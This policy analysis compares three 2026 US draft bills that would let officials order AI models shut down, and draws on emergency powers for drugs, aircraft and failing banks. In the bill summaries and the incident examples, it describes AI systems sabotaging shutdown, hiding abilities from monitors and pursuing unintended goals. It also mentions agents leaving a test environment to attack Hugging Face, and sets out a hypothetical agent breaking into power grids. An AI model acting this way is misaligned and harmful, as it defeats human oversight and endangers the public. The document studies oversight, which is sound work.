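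## Three American drafts for emergency orders against AI systems

China's emergency law specifies in advance who takes charge. The United States has no such law for AI, so in June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had to use export rules to get Claude Fable 5 taken offline. Three drafts from 2026 would create a power to issue emergency orders against AI systems, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

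Two of the three drafts are House bills from 23 July. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down a model after one of several listed incidents. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic wrote the third draft and showed it privately to members of Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. Under that draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model.

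| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Systems built with over $100 million of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Very large models from companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
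| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred outside testing | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophic harm from one of three causes |
| Fact-finder | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Commerce Department, with alerts from licensed auditors | Registered evaluators, then the Commerce Department |
| Who signs | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | Federal judge in Washington |
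| Consultation | Commerce secretary and director of national intelligence | Under secretary for AI security | Not reported |
| Measures | Suspend some users, cut off all access, stop the model running, shut it down | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use, in whole or in part | Block release or use |
| Time limits | Company reports incidents within 15 days and obeys orders "as soon as practicable" | Company reports incidents within 72 hours; orders bind on delivery | Evaluators report within 72 hours of finishing |
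| Penalties for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Not reported |
| Appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours; to an appeals court within 60 days | Hearing in the department; a court only after a final order | A judge decides before the order; later appeals not reported |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Not reported |

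The last column relies on CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The size thresholds come from a framework Anthropic published in June, and those in the draft may differ.

### What sets off an order

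Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary must first determine that one of four things has happened:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

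Only one item on the list requires any damage. Read literally, it would cover a programming agent that hid a failed test from its monitor. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

However, the trigger in the bill's text requires an incident that has already occurred, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". A test showing that a model could attack a power grid would not be enough.

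The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, as Anadolu points out. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI was running a structured test. The European Commission has a similar dispute over the AI Act's exemption for research. Congress could avoid this problem by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

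The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act before an incident occurs. Like California's SB 53, it sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to such harm by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

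Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. The secretary might still have been able to use the power, because the threshold applies to harm that might happen. The bill defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so read literally, the risk has to exist now but the harm could be years away. A court would probably read "imminent" more strictly, but the drafters could state how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

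The FRONTIER Act would only partly have settled the argument in June over Fable's jailbreak, because both sides could have quoted it. Anthropic's defence was that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The bill excludes information that people can get elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a general-purpose AI model, which weakens that defence. However, the bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available", and help from a rival's chatbot arguably is publicly available, which supports Anthropic.

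Anthropic's draft uses the same casualty and damage figures but lists fewer causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. A model that helped someone make a chemical weapon would qualify under the FRONTIER Act but apparently not under Anthropic's draft.

### Who checks the official who signs

A company that receives an order under the Kill Switch Act has 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. But an order has no expiry date, and the bill does not require the secretary to state what would end it. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had the same problem.

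The FRONTIER Act handles this better. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, every order must describe the risk, set a timetable and state the conditions for lifting it. If the developer can fix the problem, the order must also explain how. The commerce secretary must lift the order once the conditions are met or the danger has passed, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

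The secretary can start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a finished technical assessment. Before the order is issued, the company gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing that there is no time. After the order, the company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the department then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves the secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

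Those 45 days are the weakest part of the design. Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until there is a final order, so if the secretary lets the provisional order lapse, most legal objections may never reach a judge. The secretary may choose the hearing officer, who is therefore hardly independent. The secretary does not have to publish a provisional order, although four congressional committees must receive a copy within three days. The June order lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended without publication or ordinary court review. The secretary could not simply repeat it, though, because a second provisional order requires materially different facts.

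Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent agencies from sending conflicting orders, but nobody else could act if the commerce secretary hesitated. Officials could also avoid section 8 by giving a different reason for a restriction. In June, Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the technology. A future secretary could do the same and argue that section 8 does not apply.

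### Anthropic's interest in its own draft

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would need a judge's approval before suspending a model, even if it found an imminent risk. No other agency could suspend one at all. This would protect a company from an order like the one Anthropic received in June.

That history gives Anthropic a legitimate grievance and an obvious interest. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the leak put the company on the defensive. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft serves Anthropic's business and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The second claim is less certain because it depends on powers like the one Lutnick used, which no court has upheld. The criticism is stronger when the draft is compared with the FRONTIER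 Act. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but also "weaker" than the House bill.

Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act has much the same problem, since the largest developers would hire their own auditors, though the government could revoke an auditor's licence if models that the auditor approved turn out to be unsafe. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that only the very largest developers would need an auditor to judge whether their safety practices are adequate, so only their models would produce these alerts.

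Quartz (2026) reported that in June, Anthropic wanted state AI rules to survive unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. Anthropic's October draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act would also override state law in these areas, so this alone does not make Anthropic's draft weaker. But under Anthropic's draft, the public would give up those rules in exchange for an emergency power that is harder to use.

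A developer can also influence the timetable. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close* relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic put a Senate bill on hold. Newsquawk suggests the dispute was over a lasting power for Commerce to seek injunctions. If so, the dispute is odd, because Anthropic's own draft gives Commerce a similar role.

### One incident under three drafts

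Suppose a developer sells an AI agent as a hosted service and is large enough for all three drafts to apply. One January night, an agent that a customer uses to plan repairs breaks into the control systems of several electricity companies. The developer's staff discover this at hour 0. The power is still on, but a long blackout in freezing weather could kill far more than 50 people.

The Kill Switch Act applies because the agent is pursuing a goal that nobody intended and is doing so outside a test. Officials could also reasonably find an imminent risk under the other two drafts.

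The drafts set only some of the durations, and the rest are assumptions. In the example, officials take 24 hours to check the facts and decide, roughly the time between Amazon's warning about Fable and the Commerce Department's letter. The company switches the model off five hours after an order, about as long as Anthropic took. An evaluator needs five days, and a judge needs two. Everyone uses the full time allowed. The table marks a duration "text" if a draft sets it and "assumed" if not.

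| Step | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police hear of it | No separate deadline | Hour 24 (text) | Not reported |
| Evaluator finishes | Not needed | Not needed | Hour 120 (assumed) |
| Deciding department hears | Hour 360 (text: 15 days) | Hour 72 (text) | Hour 192 (text: 72 hours) |
| Department decides | Hour 384 (assumed) | Hour 96 (assumed) | Hour 216 (assumed) |
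| Judge rules | Not needed | Not needed | Hour 264 (assumed) |
| Model is off | Hour 389 (assumed) | Hour 101 (assumed) | Hour 269 (assumed) |

The model would run for about 16 days under the Kill Switch Act, 11 under Anthropic's draft and four under the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act is the slowest because the company has 15 days to report, even though one official can sign the order without a judge. If the evaluator's assessment took more than 10 days, Anthropic's draft would be the slowest.

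If the developer instead telephones the right department after an hour, both House bills lead to a shutdown at hour 30. Anthropic's draft also requires developers to report major incidents to Commerce themselves, so the department might not need to wait for an evaluator. It could go to court at hour 25, get a ruling at hour 73 and have the model shut down at hour 78. A 24-hour deadline for the judge's ruling, which American law already sets for some seizures of failing financial companies, would bring the shutdown forward to hour 54.

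Requiring a judge therefore adds a day or two, while a slow report can add two weeks. A sponsor of the Kill Switch Act who wanted faster orders could copy the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline, which would bring the shutdown forward from hour 389 to hour 101.

A shutdown under the Kill Switch Act could last indefinitely, although the company would have until hour 432 to ask for reconsideration and the secretary until hour 552 to reply. Under the FRONTIER Act, the provisional order would lapse by hour 1,176 (49 days after the discovery) unless a final order had replaced it.

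### Intrusions, competition and published weights

Even 30 hours may be too long. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law against a cyber intrusion (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Reason). The Hugging Face attack supports his view. OpenAI's agents carried out much of it within 13 hours, and only the developer or the victim could have reacted that fast.

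An order could still stop the next attack, or keep a model offline while investigators work out what happened. The Kill Switch Act might also help with the first attack, because it would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. A developer with these controls could use them long before an official contacts it. Anadolu explains that the government would get no access to the company's servers, so the company would always switch the model off itself.

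Reason also raises the concern that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". Although the timing of its introduction suggests this, the drafters must have started for other reasons, because the text is timestamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Lieu has cited the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

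Thierer worries about competition because American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. He compares AI with commercial drones, and blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's failure to build a drone industry. The comparison is weak, because none of the three drafts requires a company to get government approval before a release. A shutdown mechanism costs some money, but a company should be able to stop its own model even if no law requires it.

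The greater commercial risk falls on customers. A business that builds its product on a model could lose it overnight, as Legion LegalTech did in June, and might prefer a foreign supplier that Washington can't shut down. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this risk: the homeland security secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

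Thierer also predicts that companies would do only what the law requires and stop competing on safety, which he calls a "false baseline". This could happen with the shutdown mechanism, since CISA would publish standards for companies to copy. It seems less likely with emergency orders, because a company cannot avoid one just by meeting a fixed list of requirements.

The fines might not deter the largest companies. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could defy a Kill Switch order and pay the $20 million maximum fine with about three and a half hours' revenue. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine is half as large, but executives who wilfully disobey could go to prison.

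No penalty can recall a model whose weights are already public. A FRONTIER Act order would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the restricted model's output. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them, but probably not someone who has already downloaded the weights and works independently of them.

In *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argues that the danger already exists in models that companies keep to themselves, citing unauthorised hacks by "advanced closed-weight models". That is a good reason to pass a law that works for those models, but his bill would be almost useless against a dangerous open model. The government could stop such a model only before its release, when there may have been no incident outside testing. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both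 let officials block a release because of the risk.

### Definitions that an agency can update

Each draft limits its emergency power to large models, and the limits will become outdated. If developers need half as much computation each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations this year will take 10^26 next year. The FRONTIER Act would then no longer cover a new model that was just as dangerous. The Kill Switch Act also measures computing power in dollars, so the same amount of computation will fall below its $100 million threshold as chips get cheaper.

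Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, suggest that legislatures let agencies update such definitions, since an agency can usually change a rule faster than Congress can change a statute. This is part of a broader plan for governments to prepare for very powerful AI without regulating much yet, by collecting information, protecting whistleblowers, hiring experts and creating flexible legal powers. Governments may write bad rules if they regulate now, because they don't know when such AI will arrive or what form it will take, but if they wait until the risks are obvious, they may have no time to build the institutions they need.

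They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and the cost to fall mainly on taxpayers. That is plausible for a secure reporting channel, but less so for mandatory tests or for a definition that an agency can widen. They also argue that, with so much at stake, almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost. But officials can apply that argument only if they know which measures improve the odds, which the essay describes as very uncertain.

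LawAI makes a narrower case, for updating thresholds, in its comments on a draft report for California's government. A threshold may cover systems that prove harmless, or miss small models that become dangerous through better methods or by learning from larger ones. LawAI warns that legislators tend to leave out an updating mechanism unless someone fights for it. The final version of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had almost no provision for updating.

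The two House bills take opposite approaches. The Kill Switch Act requires the homeland security secretary to redefine which companies and systems it covers within 90 days of enactment and then every year. The secretary could use this power to fix an apparent drafting error. The bill covers companies that earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means each model separately, the law would not cover a new model until it had a full year of sales. It might never cover a model that a company uses only internally, because it applies only to companies that also offer the technology to others.

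The secretary could also widen the definitions, and the bill lists factors to consider but sets no outer limit. The same official who signs emergency orders would then decide which companies can receive them. But the list of incidents would stay in the statute, so a new kind of danger could still require a new law.

The FRONTIER Act allows the under secretary to raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as narrow. Each change must go through notice-and-comment and then wait at least 180 days to take effect. These limits protect small developers from a sudden expansion of the law. But the under secretary must consider improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and chips, which are mainly a reason to lower the computing threshold. One compromise would let the under secretary lower it for a year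 at a time, with Congress deciding whether to make the change permanent.

### Pre-release tests with a deadline

Officials can also respond faster to an incident report if they have already examined the model and know what it can do and which safeguards it has. Winter and Bullock want governments to build the capacity for both voluntary and mandatory testing.

The executive order of 2 June already provides for a voluntary 30-day review window. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* explains that national security officials had 60 days to set it up and develop a way of deciding which models to cover. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would assess the largest developers at least every six months. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2.8 between assessments six months apart. The bill reduces this problem by requiring an extra report within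 seven days of an auditor realising that an earlier finding no longer holds.

A deadline makes testing tolerable for developers because they can plan a launch around it. But if testers run late, the model may go on sale anyway. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, and a government centre can test two models at a time and needs the full 30 days for each. If four companies submit models in the same week, the centre will only start testing two of them when their deadlines expire. Testers can also run late because they have found something strange, and releasing the model then would be especially risky.

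The opposite rule, under which no model goes on sale until the testers finish, would turn a test into a licence, which the executive order expressly rules out. It would also delay developers' releases when the government is short of staff. Thierer's drone example fits this rule much better than it fits the emergency orders.

Allowing a single extension, for a stated reason, would avoid the worst of both. Suppose that ten more days would cost a developer $200 million in delayed sales and that a dangerous release would do $10 billion in damage. The extension is then worth its cost if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing that release. For most models the chance would ordinarily be lower, so an automatic delay for all of them would be wasteful. The chance might well be higher than 2% for a model that has just tried to break out of its test environment.

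The 30 days should start only when the testers have working access, so that a developer gains nothing by delaying it. During an extension, the company could release the model to a small group of customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. The extension would need a fixed end. Otherwise a government could keep a company it disliked off the market just by testing slowly, and the company would have no order to challenge in court.

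## Fast procedures for drugs, aircraft and failing banks

The drafters of the American AI bills could copy older emergency powers. US officials can already ban a new drug, ground a type of aircraft or take over a failing financial company before the ordinary procedure is complete. How fast they have acted has depended on their legal powers, the evidence they already had and what would happen if they did nothing.

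### Temporary bans on new drugs

A chemist can slightly alter a banned drug and sell the new version until that is banned too. The ordinary American procedure for controlling a drug is badly suited to preventing this. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) must ask the health department for a scientific evaluation covering eight factors, including how the drug works and how easily people become dependent on it. The department must answer within a "reasonable time", and the DEA cannot go ahead if the department opposes control. If the department agrees, the DEA must offer a hearing before making a formal rule, which the courts can review.

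Congress created a faster route in 1984, now in section 811(h) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code. Under it, the DEA considers only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. The DEA must take the health department's comments into account but can overrule them. Britain has had a similar power since 2011, under section 2A of the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971.

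| | US temporary scheduling | UK temporary class drug order |
|---|---|---|
| Required finding | Control is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety" | People misuse the drug or are likely to, and this can cause harm |
| Who advises | Health department | Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, or only its chair if the matter is urgent |
| Notice before the order | At least 30 days | None |
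| Duration | 2 years, plus up to 1 more while ordinary proceedings continue | 1 year |
| Role of the legislature | None | Both Houses must approve within 40 days, not counting longer recesses |

The American statute also bars judicial review of the order, but the Supreme Court held in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a defendant can challenge it in a criminal trial. In both countries, a full review is supposed to take place while the temporary order is in force.

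#### Six weeks instead of a year and a half

In 2026 British ministers made a temporary class drug order for the first time in a decade, covering seven orphines, which are very potent synthetic opioids. The advisory council published its report on 30 April. According to UK Parliament's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2026* (2026), the order became law on 8 June and took effect on 11 June, 42 days after the report. A Commons committee backed it on 7 July, ten days before it would have lapsed.

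The ordinary route took far longer for nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) Order 2024* (2024) dates the council's first advice to July 2022, so at least 17 months passed before the 2024 order. Some of that time was useful, because the council sent two addenda and the final order covered more drugs than the first advice.

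The temporary order against orphines came quickly once the council had reported, but most of the delay came before that advice, just as most of the delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI's email. Orphines had reached the British market in large quantities in the spring of 2025. Westminster Brief's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2026* (2026) reproduces the debate, in which the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said they had been involved in at least 22 deaths, 14 of them between December and March.

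Canada acted with less evidence of harm at home. In May 2026 it announced one-year controls on two orphines and an ingredient, to take effect 30 days later. One of the two, spirobrorphine, had been found only in other countries, according to Health Canada's *Government of Canada takes quick action to disrupt illegal drug production* (2026). Governments could use foreign evidence about AI models in the same way. A hosted model is much the same product in Ottawa as in London, so if testers in one country find that it is dangerous, their finding is relevant in the other.

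An order that covers only a few drugs is easier to justify but also easier to evade. The British council recommended that the temporary order cover only the seven named drugs, because the evidence against them was strongest, and that the permanent law also cover two broader chemical groups. According to the UK government's *Circular 002/2026* (2026), the temporary order bans making, importing and selling the drugs, but simple possession becomes an offence only under the permanent law.

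#### The two-year order that lasted seven

In February 2018, the DEA went much further and temporarily banned every chemical that differs from fentanyl in one or more of five specified ways, unless another rule already covered it. The class includes thousands of substances, many of them never studied and some perhaps never made.

The DEA wanted to stop traffickers from evading the law by making new variants, and the ban may have worked. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, found that police and customs officers came across fewer of the fentanyl variants that had no individual ban after the broader ban took effect, but it did not establish why. GAO's interviewees also worried that people could go to prison over substances that turn out to be harmless.

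The health department still hadn't finished its full review of the class in March 2021, more than three years after the order. Congress first extended the order on the day it was due to expire. It extended the order ten times in all, by the Congressional Research Service's count, before making the ban permanent in July 2025. The service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that the new law has no fast procedure for lifting controls on a substance that proves to carry little risk.

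Britain's narrower orders have mostly kept to their time limit. In 2016 ministers decided against doubling the maximum from 12 to 24 months, because 12 months had been enough for a full assessment in every case but one, according to the UK government's *TCDOs and ACMD position on methylphenidate-based NPS* (2016). Experts can study seven drugs in a year but not thousands, and legislators do not want to be blamed for legalising a fentanyl variant because a study is late.

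An AI order could borrow the reduced list of factors, the named official and the expiry date. It could also identify its target exactly, by the model's name and version number. Compliance would be easier than with drugs if the developer hosts the model itself, because the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Drug traffickers have no equivalent control and no wish to comply. A model with published weights is more like a drug, because anyone can copy it. Officials would also be strongly tempted to ban a whole class of models, since a developer or user can alter a model slightly. A class-wide ban would create the same problem as with fentanyl, because officials would have to evaluate a great many systems before the order expired.

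AI regulators lack the kind of evidence that drug officials use to show a hazard. The British council had toxicology results, treatment data and 206 reports of orphines in drug samples from several countries. An unreleased model has no such record, and the first useful evidence about it may come from the company that wants to sell it.

### Grounding an aircraft

A regulator must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can put the aircraft into service. So by the time an emergency arises, the regulator has already examined the aircraft and knows who operates it.

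If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to inspect or repair the aircraft, or to fly it differently. The FAA ordinarily proposes a directive and takes public comments before issuing it. In an emergency, it sends the directive straight to operators, who are bound by it on receipt, and publishes it afterwards. A separate statute, 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), has a condition that is unusually easy to meet. It lets the head of the FAA issue immediate orders, with or without notice, if the head "is of the opinion that an emergency exists".

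The FAA can act very quickly. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked in Boston, and nine days later a battery failure forced another 787 to land in Japan. That same day the FAA issued an emergency directive grounding 787s in the United States, although nobody had died and nobody knew exactly why the batteries were failing.

#### The 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

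| Date | Event | Days since the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | The Lion Air crash kills 189 people | 0 |
| 7 November | The FAA issues an emergency directive | 9 |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 | 132 |
| 11 March | China grounds the aircraft, followed by Indonesia | 133 |
| 11 March | The FAA tells other regulators that the aircraft is still airworthy | 133 |
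| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, the EU and India act | 134 |
| 13 March | Canada grounds it, and the United States follows hours later | 135 |

The November directive shows that the fast procedure worked. It required airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals within three days, so that pilots would know how to counter the nose-down movements. In December 2018 an FAA risk analysis, which a House committee released a year later, estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. But the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

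After the second crash, regulators with much the same facts reached opposite decisions. The Chinese authority considered it sufficient grounds for action that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off. On 12 March the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The FAA grounded the aircraft the next day, and Elwell cited refined satellite data and crash-site evidence linking the two accidents. Canada's transport minister had cited satellite data that morning.

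The four months between the crashes mattered more than those two days, though the two days are better known. Nobody died in a 737 MAX between 11 and 13 March, but a grounding before 10 March would have saved 157 people. The FAA's failure to act by then is partly excusable because no other country, including China, had grounded the aircraft either, and because the early investigation of the Lion Air crash also raised questions about the airline's maintenance and the crew's response. But the FAA had the risk analysis, and it could have grounded the aircraft without waiting for another country or for proof of the cause, as it had with the 787.

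The most plausible difference is that grounding the 737 MAX would have disrupted more American airlines and called the FAA's own judgment into question. In 2013 only one American airline flew the 787, and it had six of them. By 2019 three large American airlines relied on the 737 MAX. The FAA had also certified the MAX's flight-control software after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own staff. When the American grounding came, it lasted 20 months, and by January 2020 Boeing expected the crisis to cost it more than $18 billion.

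Some features of this system would suit AI. Aviation law treats a flaw in one aircraft as a warning about every other aircraft of that design, and the reasoning is stronger for AI, since all copies of a model have the same weights. An AI regulator could also choose between requiring a small fix, such as a new filter, and ordering a full suspension. The low threshold for action is also easy to copy, though the FAA's hesitation suggests that it would not make a reluctant official act.

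The investigation would be much harder to reproduce for AI. Airliners carry flight recorders, and investigators independent of both the manufacturer and the regulator have a legal right to read them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the most useful logs belonged to OpenAI. Most countries also don't certify AI models, so their regulators have no certificate to suspend. A country can always ban a foreign aircraft from its airspace, but Britain would struggle to keep out a model that runs in Virginia.

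### Taking over a failing financial company

The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 convinced Congress that ordinary bankruptcy was too slow and disruptive for a large financial company. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore created orderly liquidation, in which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes control of the company and winds it down.

1. **Two bodies recommend it.** The Federal Reserve's board and the FDIC's board must each agree by a two-thirds majority. (Other officials replace the FDIC for stockbrokers and insurers.)
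2. **The Treasury secretary decides.** After consulting the president, the secretary must make seven findings, including that the company is in default or in danger of it, that bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability and that no private buyer or investor can prevent the failure.
3. **The company responds.** If its board consents, the FDIC takes over without a court. If not, the secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington.
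4. **The court has 24 hours.** It holds a confidential hearing and reviews only two of the seven findings: that the firm counts as a financial company, and that it is in default or danger of default. It can reject them only if they are arbitrary and capricious, a standard that favours the government.
5. **Silence means yes.** If the judge does not rule in time, the law grants the petition automatically and the FDIC takes over.

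The company can appeal, but no court can suspend the liquidation in the meantime. The FDIC's appointment ends after three years, but can be extended up to twice, by one year each time, to complete the liquidation.

The judge can rule within the 24-hour limit partly because there is little to decide. The court does not review the most debatable finding, that bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. A company may have a day to answer a case that officials have been preparing for weeks, and it cannot contest the main reason for the takeover. Three institutions must agree before the case reaches the judge, which is a real safeguard, although the president appoints most of the people involved.

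#### A weekend in March 2023

When Silicon Valley Bank failed, officials had never used orderly liquidation. It would not have applied to the bank anyway, because Title II excludes insured banks, over which the FDIC has older powers.

On Wednesday 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. On Friday California's banking regulator closed the bank and put the FDIC in charge. Because most of the deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, many companies did not know whether they could pay their staff the following week.

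The FDIC normally has to resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which could have left Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors with losses. An exception for systemic risk lifts this requirement if two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommend it and the Treasury secretary agrees after consulting the president. On Sunday evening, officials announced that they had used the exception for Silicon Valley Bank and for Signature Bank in New York, which had closed that day. Depositors had access to all their money on Monday morning.

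The sequence took four days from the announced loss and about two from the closure. Everyone knew the deadline was Monday, when the markets and payroll systems would reopen. The statute named the decision-makers. The FDIC had also closed about 500 banks in the years after 2008, usually on a Friday, so its staff had plenty of practice.

Supervisors had moved much more slowly before the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's own review in April 2023 found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed and that supervisors had not pushed hard enough for it to fix the problems. As in the 737 MAX case, officials had a warning and the power to act on it, and the failure came sooner than they expected. The FDIC initially estimated that protecting the two banks' uninsured depositors cost about $16 billion, which it charged to other banks. Some economists object that large depositors now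 have less reason to care whether a bank is safe.

AI has no equivalent of the trigger in bank law. Examiners can judge whether a bank is able to pay its depositors from accounts they have seen for years. Judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid requires a prediction, and in June experts disagreed over a much smaller question, Fable's jailbreak. The closest equivalent to the Monday morning deadline for reopening a failed bank is a model's planned release date, which the developer can set and move.

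The advance planning required of banks would be easier to apply to AI. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest banking groups to file plans explaining how they could be wound down. An AI developer could likewise file a plan explaining how to switch off its model, which customers would lose service and what they could use instead. Officials could then learn about obstacles before an emergency. With Fable, they discovered during the emergency that the developer could not separate foreign users from American ones.

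### When a deadline passes without a decision

A statute can specify in advance what happens if an official, a judge or a legislature does nothing. Such a default rule takes almost no effort to write, and it can matter more than the deadline.

| Procedure | Named decision-maker | Expiry | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US drug scheduling | DEA, after the health department's advice | None | The drug stays uncontrolled |
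| US temporary drug order | DEA | 2 years, plus up to 1 | The ban ends |
| UK temporary drug order | Home Office ministers | 1 year | The ban ends after 40 days without Parliament's approval |
| FAA emergency grounding | Head of the FAA | None | Before an order, the aircraft flies; after one, it stays grounded |
| Orderly liquidation | Treasury secretary, then a judge | 3 years, plus up to 2 | The FDIC takes over after 24 hours |
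| June 2026 order against Fable 5 | Commerce secretary | None | The restriction continues |

Orderly liquidation is the only one of these procedures in which the government gains a new power if a judge doesn't rule in time. If the judge took a week to decide, the company would collapse in the meantime, which in practice would be a ruling against the government. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that is attacking hospitals, but not to a model that its developer plans to release next month. Granting a power by default is also safer when two boards and the Treasury have already approved its use than when only a single cabinet secretary has.

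A judge would also find it much harder to assess an AI model in 24 hours than a balance sheet, and would probably either miss the deadline or defer to the government. For an attack in progress, it would be better to let the order take effect at once and lapse after, say, seven days unless a judge confirms it. The government could then act immediately, and the judge would have time to hear from an independent expert. British drug orders also take effect first and lapse unless Parliament confirms them.

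Expiry puts pressure on whoever has to renew the order, but the fentanyl case shows that this pressure is weak when renewal is easy and letting the order lapse looks dangerous. A legislature could allow a second renewal only once a review is finished, or limit each renewal to the substances (or models) that somebody has studied. Either rule would have given the health department a reason to finish at least part of its work.

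The 737 MAX needed a different kind of default, because the FAA did not ground it after the first crash. Suppose the law had required the FAA to ground any new aircraft type 60 days after a fatal crash unless the agency's head certified in writing that the aircraft was safe to fly. The deadline would have fallen on 28 December 2018, after the risk analysis and 72 days before the second crash. The head of the FAA might have signed anyway, but personally signing that statement with an estimate of 15 fatal crashes on file would have been harder than leaving the decision unmade.

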